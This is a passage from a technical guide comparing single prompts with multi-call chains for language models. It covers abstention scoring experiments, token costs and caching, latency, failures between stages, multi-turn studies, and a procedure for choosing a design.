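S = (a × correct answers − b × wrong answers) ÷ (a × number of questions)

A model that gets everything right scores 1, and one that declines every question scores 0. If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is greater than b ÷ (a + b). When a is 8 and b is 1, this threshold is 11%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should answer every question.

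Ordinary models often failed to adapt to the scoring. Under one extreme scoring rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. Given a simple gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, they declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could compare expected values, but often failed to do so when they also had to answer a question.

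The researchers therefore treated answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer as three separate skills. In the staged version, the call that answered the question did not include the scoring rule.

Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took the test on 448 GPQA questions. The table shows their scores when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 8.

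| Prompt | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no scoring rule | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Question and scoring rule | −1.74 | −1.41 |
| Three skills in one prompt | −1.94 | −1.68 |
| Three skills in separate calls | −0.52 | −0.23 |

Both models did much better with separate calls than with the stepwise prompt, even though they reasoned before answering in every condition. Listing the skills in one prompt did not help. With a penalty of 4 points, separate calls scored −0.06 for o3-mini and −0.17 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.54 and −0.47 for the prompt that only added the scoring rule.

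However, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. The improvement also doesn't prove that separate calls helped them recognise which answers were likely to be wrong. If o3-mini answered every question when it didn't know the scoring rule, its score of −1.69 means it was right about 70% of the time. Declining 70% of the questions at random would then have raised its score to about −0.51, almost exactly its score with separate calls. For DeepSeek-R1, declining about 86% at random would have had the same effect.

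Positive scores are better evidence, because declining at random can bring a negative score closer to 0 but not above it. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, scored −0.17 on MMLU with the stepwise prompt and 0.33 with separate calls, so with separate calls it must have had some success in choosing which questions to decline.

Models did worse with separate calls when the scoring favored guessing. With 8 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, six ordinary models averaged 0.410 on GPQA when they saw only the question, 0.392 with the stepwise prompt and 0.364 with separate calls. The researchers attribute the loss to models declining questions they should have guessed on, and recommend removing the option to decline in such cases. Separate calls appear to have made the models more cautious, which lowered their scores here but raised them when wrong answers carried a large penalty.

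The researchers also tested two versions of the second call, one with the answer's letter and the model's rationale, and one with only the letter. Confidence estimates for the six ordinary models on MMLU were closer to their actual accuracy without the rationale, and the final scores were higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. A likely explanation is that a convincing rationale makes an answer seem more certain than it is.

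This benefit requires a separate call, because when a reasoning model answers a question and estimates its confidence in the same output, its reasoning trace stays in the context. A second call can leave out the trace, but the model may write a similar argument again when it considers the answer. The experiment's reported results do not include this comparison for reasoning models.

Newer models have replaced both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the gap may have changed. The test also didn't give both designs the same amount of reasoning, because three calls to a reasoning model produce three traces. To find out whether separate calls help a current model, a developer could compare them with a single call at a higher effort setting that uses about the same total number of tokens. If the model can decline to answer, the developer should also record how often it does so and how accurate its remaining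 answers are, since a better score may only mean it answers less often.

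## What separate stages cost and how to choose

Developers pay for both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In a second call, the model usually has to read the whole context again, so staging costs more even when it adds no output. Staging also takes more time, and information can be lost or changed between calls.

### Tokens and prices

Suppose the context has 2,000 tokens, the reasoning 150 and the response 250. The table leaves out the instructions for each stage.

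| | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2,000 | 400 |
| First of two calls | 2,000 | 150 |
| Second of two calls | 2,150 | 250 |
| Two calls together | 4,150 | 400 |

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for several models, and on every one an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Two calls therefore cost only 54% more than one, even though they use more than twice as many input tokens.

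Caching reduces the difference. Anthropic can store the processed beginning of a prompt, which makes that part much cheaper in a later request that starts with exactly the same text. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a million tokens cost $2 to read, $10 to write, $2.50 to read and store, and $0.10 to read from the cache. The table shows the cost in dollars of 1,000 conversations.

| Design | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
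|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.40 | 8.00 | 32.00 |
| Two calls, no caching | 0.62 | 12.30 | 49.20 |
| Two calls, context cached | 0.49 | 9.50 | 37.60 |
| Two calls, second sees only the reasoning | 0.42 | 8.30 | 33.20 |

Caching saves money only if the text that the stages share comes first, with each stage's own instructions after it. Giving each stage a different system prompt would lose the discount, because the system prompt comes before the conversation. On the newest models, the shared text must also have at least 512 tokens.

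The second call also has to start within five minutes of the start of the first. If a reviewer needs longer, the developer can pay $4 per million tokens to store the text for an hour. But two Sonnet calls then cost $12.50 per 1,000 conversations, slightly more than without caching.

According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for its coding tool, each model has its own cache, so using two different models also loses the discount. If Haiku 5.5 writes the reasoning and Sonnet 5.5 writes the response, 1,000 conversations still cost $7.08, less than they would in one pass with Sonnet, because the cheaper model writes 150 of the 400 tokens. However, Haiku's reasoning may be worse.

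Costs grow faster in long chains. If n calls each read a context of C tokens and all the earlier output, and each writes w tokens, then:

tokens read = nC + w × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten calls that each write 150 tokens would read 26,750 tokens with the context above, compared with 2,000 in one pass.

With a reasoning model, the extra reasoning tokens can cost more than the extra input tokens. If the second call writes its own 1,000-token trace, that adds $10 per 1,000 conversations with Sonnet 5.5, which is more than the entire one-pass cost in the table.

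### Delay

Microsoft gives a formula for how long a call takes:

time to last token = time to first token + (time between tokens × tokens written)

Suppose the first token takes 0.6 seconds and each further one 0.02 seconds. Writing 400 tokens then takes 8.6 seconds in one pass (0.6 + 400 × 0.02) and 9.2 seconds in two calls. If the software hides the reasoning and shows the response as the model writes it, the user sees the first word after 3.6 seconds in one pass and 4.2 seconds with two calls. Reading the context twice affects time less than cost, because a prompt token adds much less time than a written one.

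OpenAI's *Latency optimization* recommends combining sequential steps in a single prompt to avoid the extra wait. Caching can also shorten the wait, by up to 85% for long prompts according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), though a context of 2,000 tokens would probably benefit less.

A faster model may save more time than merging two calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. In the example above, it could cut writing time from 8 seconds to 3.2.

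### Failures between the calls

A call can use only what its prompt contains, so a chain of calls can lose information. In Lazarev's system for research digests, for example, the last call receives only the summaries of the themes, not the papers' abstracts.

If a summary omits an important result, the last call can't restore it. The summary will still read smoothly, so the gap is easy to miss. Developers can find such gaps by listing the facts that a response needs and checking at which stage any of them disappear.

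A later stage can also treat an early guess as fact. The careers chatbot's first call might produce "possibly dismissed from the last job", and the second might drop "possibly". This failure shows up as a confident statement in the reply that nothing in the user's message supports. Having the first call quote the words behind each claim helps a reviewer see when a claim has no support.

Separate stages can also contradict each other. The first call might describe the applicant as anxious, while the second, which also receives the applicant's message, interprets it as only a request for information and produces a brisk reply. A reviewer who approved the first call's assessment would expect the reply to be reassuring. Comparing a sample of replies with their assessments would reveal the mismatch.

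Contradictions can also arise when software merges the results of separate calls. In *Are You Sure You're Positive?*, Ventirozos, Appleby and Shardlow (2025) had models list what customers liked and disliked in reviews, such as good food but poor service at a restaurant. They used six prompts with the same steps in different orders, then pooled the results. Models with three billion parameters gave far more conflicting verdicts on the same category than models with 70 billion or more. On average, the best way to combine the results was to keep the complete list in which the model was most confident.

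Finally, the software may be unable to read what a call returns. Lazarev's first call has to return its themes and paper numbers as JSON, a format that programs can parse. A missing bracket would stop the chain, which is easy to notice, but a wrong paper number could put a paper under the wrong theme without any warning.

Ventirozos and colleagues repaired some of these errors automatically. Their software ignored any text outside the requested list and replaced each misspelled category with the closest permitted one. Such repairs keep a system running, but they can turn a wrong answer into one that looks valid, so developers should record how often the repairs occur.

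### When information arrives over several turns

Some well-known results seem to show that dividing a task harms performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then revealed at most one more piece per turn.

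Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several prompts than when it was given complete. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one prompt, the models kept 95% of their performance with the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. With split instructions, the models often guessed missing details, answered too early and then relied on those answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

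A designed chain differs from this experiment because it doesn't have to withhold information when it divides the work. The developer has the whole context before the first call and can give each call a task it can finish. The models in the experiment had to respond before they had the information they needed, and nobody told them more would follow.

One of the extra tests by Laban and colleagues is closer to a chain. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and each time the model translated everything it had received so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once, probably because a model can translate most sentences separately.

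The main result is therefore weak evidence against chains, but a good reason not to start one before the user has explained what they need. The problem persists in newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and scores fell by 0.14 to 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found similar losses when models had to combine several facts to answer a question, even when a search system supplied documents.

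Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused failures, which matters for any chain that passes on its earlier output. They replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain was 108 of 1,924 conversations, or less than 6 percentage points, and some of the changes may have occurred only because the model answered a second time.

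Removing the replies helped all five models choose the right software commands, but it made four of them worse at writing code, perhaps because their earlier code was a useful starting point. Developers should therefore test which earlier output to pass on, rather than always including all of it or none of it.

An extra stage can recover some of the performance a model loses when information arrives in pieces. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a first call rewrote the scattered conversation as one complete request, and a second call answered it. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with complete instructions, 48.5% with the information in pieces, and 72.6% when the rewriting stage was added.

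The gain depended on what that stage did. For GPT-4o mini, summarising the conversation raised the score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, while rewriting it as a request raised the score to 73.9%. The rewriting call followed rules that another model had derived from 20 failed conversations in the same benchmark, so the method may help less with real users, whose phrasing varies more.

### Chains compared with single prompts

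In the comparison of research digests described earlier, the chain succeeded in its only run, while the single prompt failed in three of its six runs. But a chain that failed just as often would have had a 50% chance of succeeding in that one run.

The quality scores are also inconclusive, partly because they depend on a single expert's digest. The chain had slightly higher precision, the share of its text that matched the expert's (0.535 against 0.510 for the single prompt), and slightly higher recall, the share of the expert's text that it reproduced (0.482 against 0.464). But the single prompt's figures are averages of only three successful runs, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

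One of the single prompt's failures was off topic, and the printed version of the prompt names finance as the field, although the papers were about education. Lazarev printed a simplified version, so the original may have named the right field.

Even if the single prompt's true failure rate were 50%, the chain would not be the obvious choice, because software can check for a missing conclusion and try again. If failures are independent, the single prompt would need two attempts on average, so the model would process the abstracts twice. The chain also processes them about twice, once to group them and once to summarise each group. However, an off-topic digest is harder to detect automatically than a missing conclusion.

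A single prompt sometimes works as well as separate calls. In preliminary tests on customer reviews, Ventirozos and colleagues found that requesting each element in a separate call was no better than listing the steps in one prompt, so they used one prompt for their main experiment. Mao and colleagues likewise found little difference between the two approaches when a model rewrote search queries, and separate calls lowered scores in the test where a wrong guess did little harm.

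Anthropic's *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance* recommends chaining prompts because each subtask then gets the model's full attention, while OpenAI recommends combining steps to save time. Developers can choose between the two by testing whether the model can handle the combined task.

### A procedure for choosing

Four decisions narrow the choice before any testing:

1. Decide which kind of transparency the system needs. If people only need reasoning they can read, one pass provides it. If the response must depend on the reasoning, consider a second call that doesn't see the original message. If people need to know what really influenced the model, neither design guarantees it, and the developer should run hint tests.
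2. Decide who or what will inspect the intermediate result. If no person or program will check it before the response begins, staging loses one of its main advantages.
3. Estimate the cost of a wrong intermediate result. This includes whether the error would reach the response and whether someone would catch it there.
4. Decide how long the response must be. For a few paragraphs, first try asking for more detail in the same prompt. For many thousands of words, writing one section per call may be necessary if the model usually stops early.

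The third decision often comes down to whether staging costs less than the bad responses it prevents. With the context cached, staging adds $1.50 per 1,000 conversations with Sonnet 5.5. If it prevents one bad response in those 1,000, it is worthwhile when a bad response costs more than $1.50. A reviewer's time usually costs far more than the tokens. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends a minute on each of the 1,000 conversations, the extra cost is about $1,000. If the review prevents 20 bad responses, it is worthwhile when each would have cost more than about $50.

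If both designs still seem reasonable, the developer should run them on the same inputs, with the same context, the same wording for each task and the same limit on total tokens written, including any thinking. The developer should also record the full cost and delay, because the two designs can read different numbers of tokens even under the same writing limit.

A judge comparing quality should see each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. Detecting a small difference takes many pairs, because even if two designs are equally good, one of them will win at least 60 of 100 decided comparisons about 6% of the time. Counting the required facts in each response is also useful.

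Failures need to be counted separately, and a few successful runs are weak evidence that a design is reliable. A design that completes 60 runs without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 5%.

### A casual reply and a medical letter

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their football team has lost again and asks it to suggest a film. Considering the user's mood may help the chatbot, but nobody will inspect its reasoning. A wrong guess does little harm, because the user can reject the film and ask for another. The reply needs only two or three sentences, and the user wants it quickly.

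One pass is the natural choice here, and a direct answer may be good enough. Separate stages would be worth testing if the developer's model were small and confused the description of the user's mood with the reply, as Alpaca did in *Cue-CoT*.

Suppose a hospital wants to turn a consultation's notes into a letter to the patient's family doctor, and a clinician reviews every letter. In a staged design, the first call lists the diagnoses, medicines, doses and follow-up plans, and quotes the line of the notes that supports each item. The clinician corrects the list, and the second call writes the letter.

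If the notes record that the patient stopped taking ibuprofen because of a kidney problem, but the list includes it as a current medicine, the clinician can correct one line. Otherwise, the mistake could affect both the letter's list of medicines and its treatment advice.

The developer must also decide whether to give the second call the notes. If it gets only the corrected list, it can't misread the line about ibuprofen again, but it also can't include anything the list left out. The clinician still has to read the letter, because the second call can introduce new mistakes, such as a wrong dose.

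The case for staging is stronger here than for the film recommendation, but one pass could still do better in a test. A model can write the list and the letter in one output, and for a short letter the clinician may find it quicker to correct the text directly than to review the list first. Even without caching, the second call adds less than two cents per letter with Fable 5.2 and the token counts above, so its price hardly matters. The hospital should try both designs on the same past consultations and measure how many errors remain after the clinician's review and how long the review takes.
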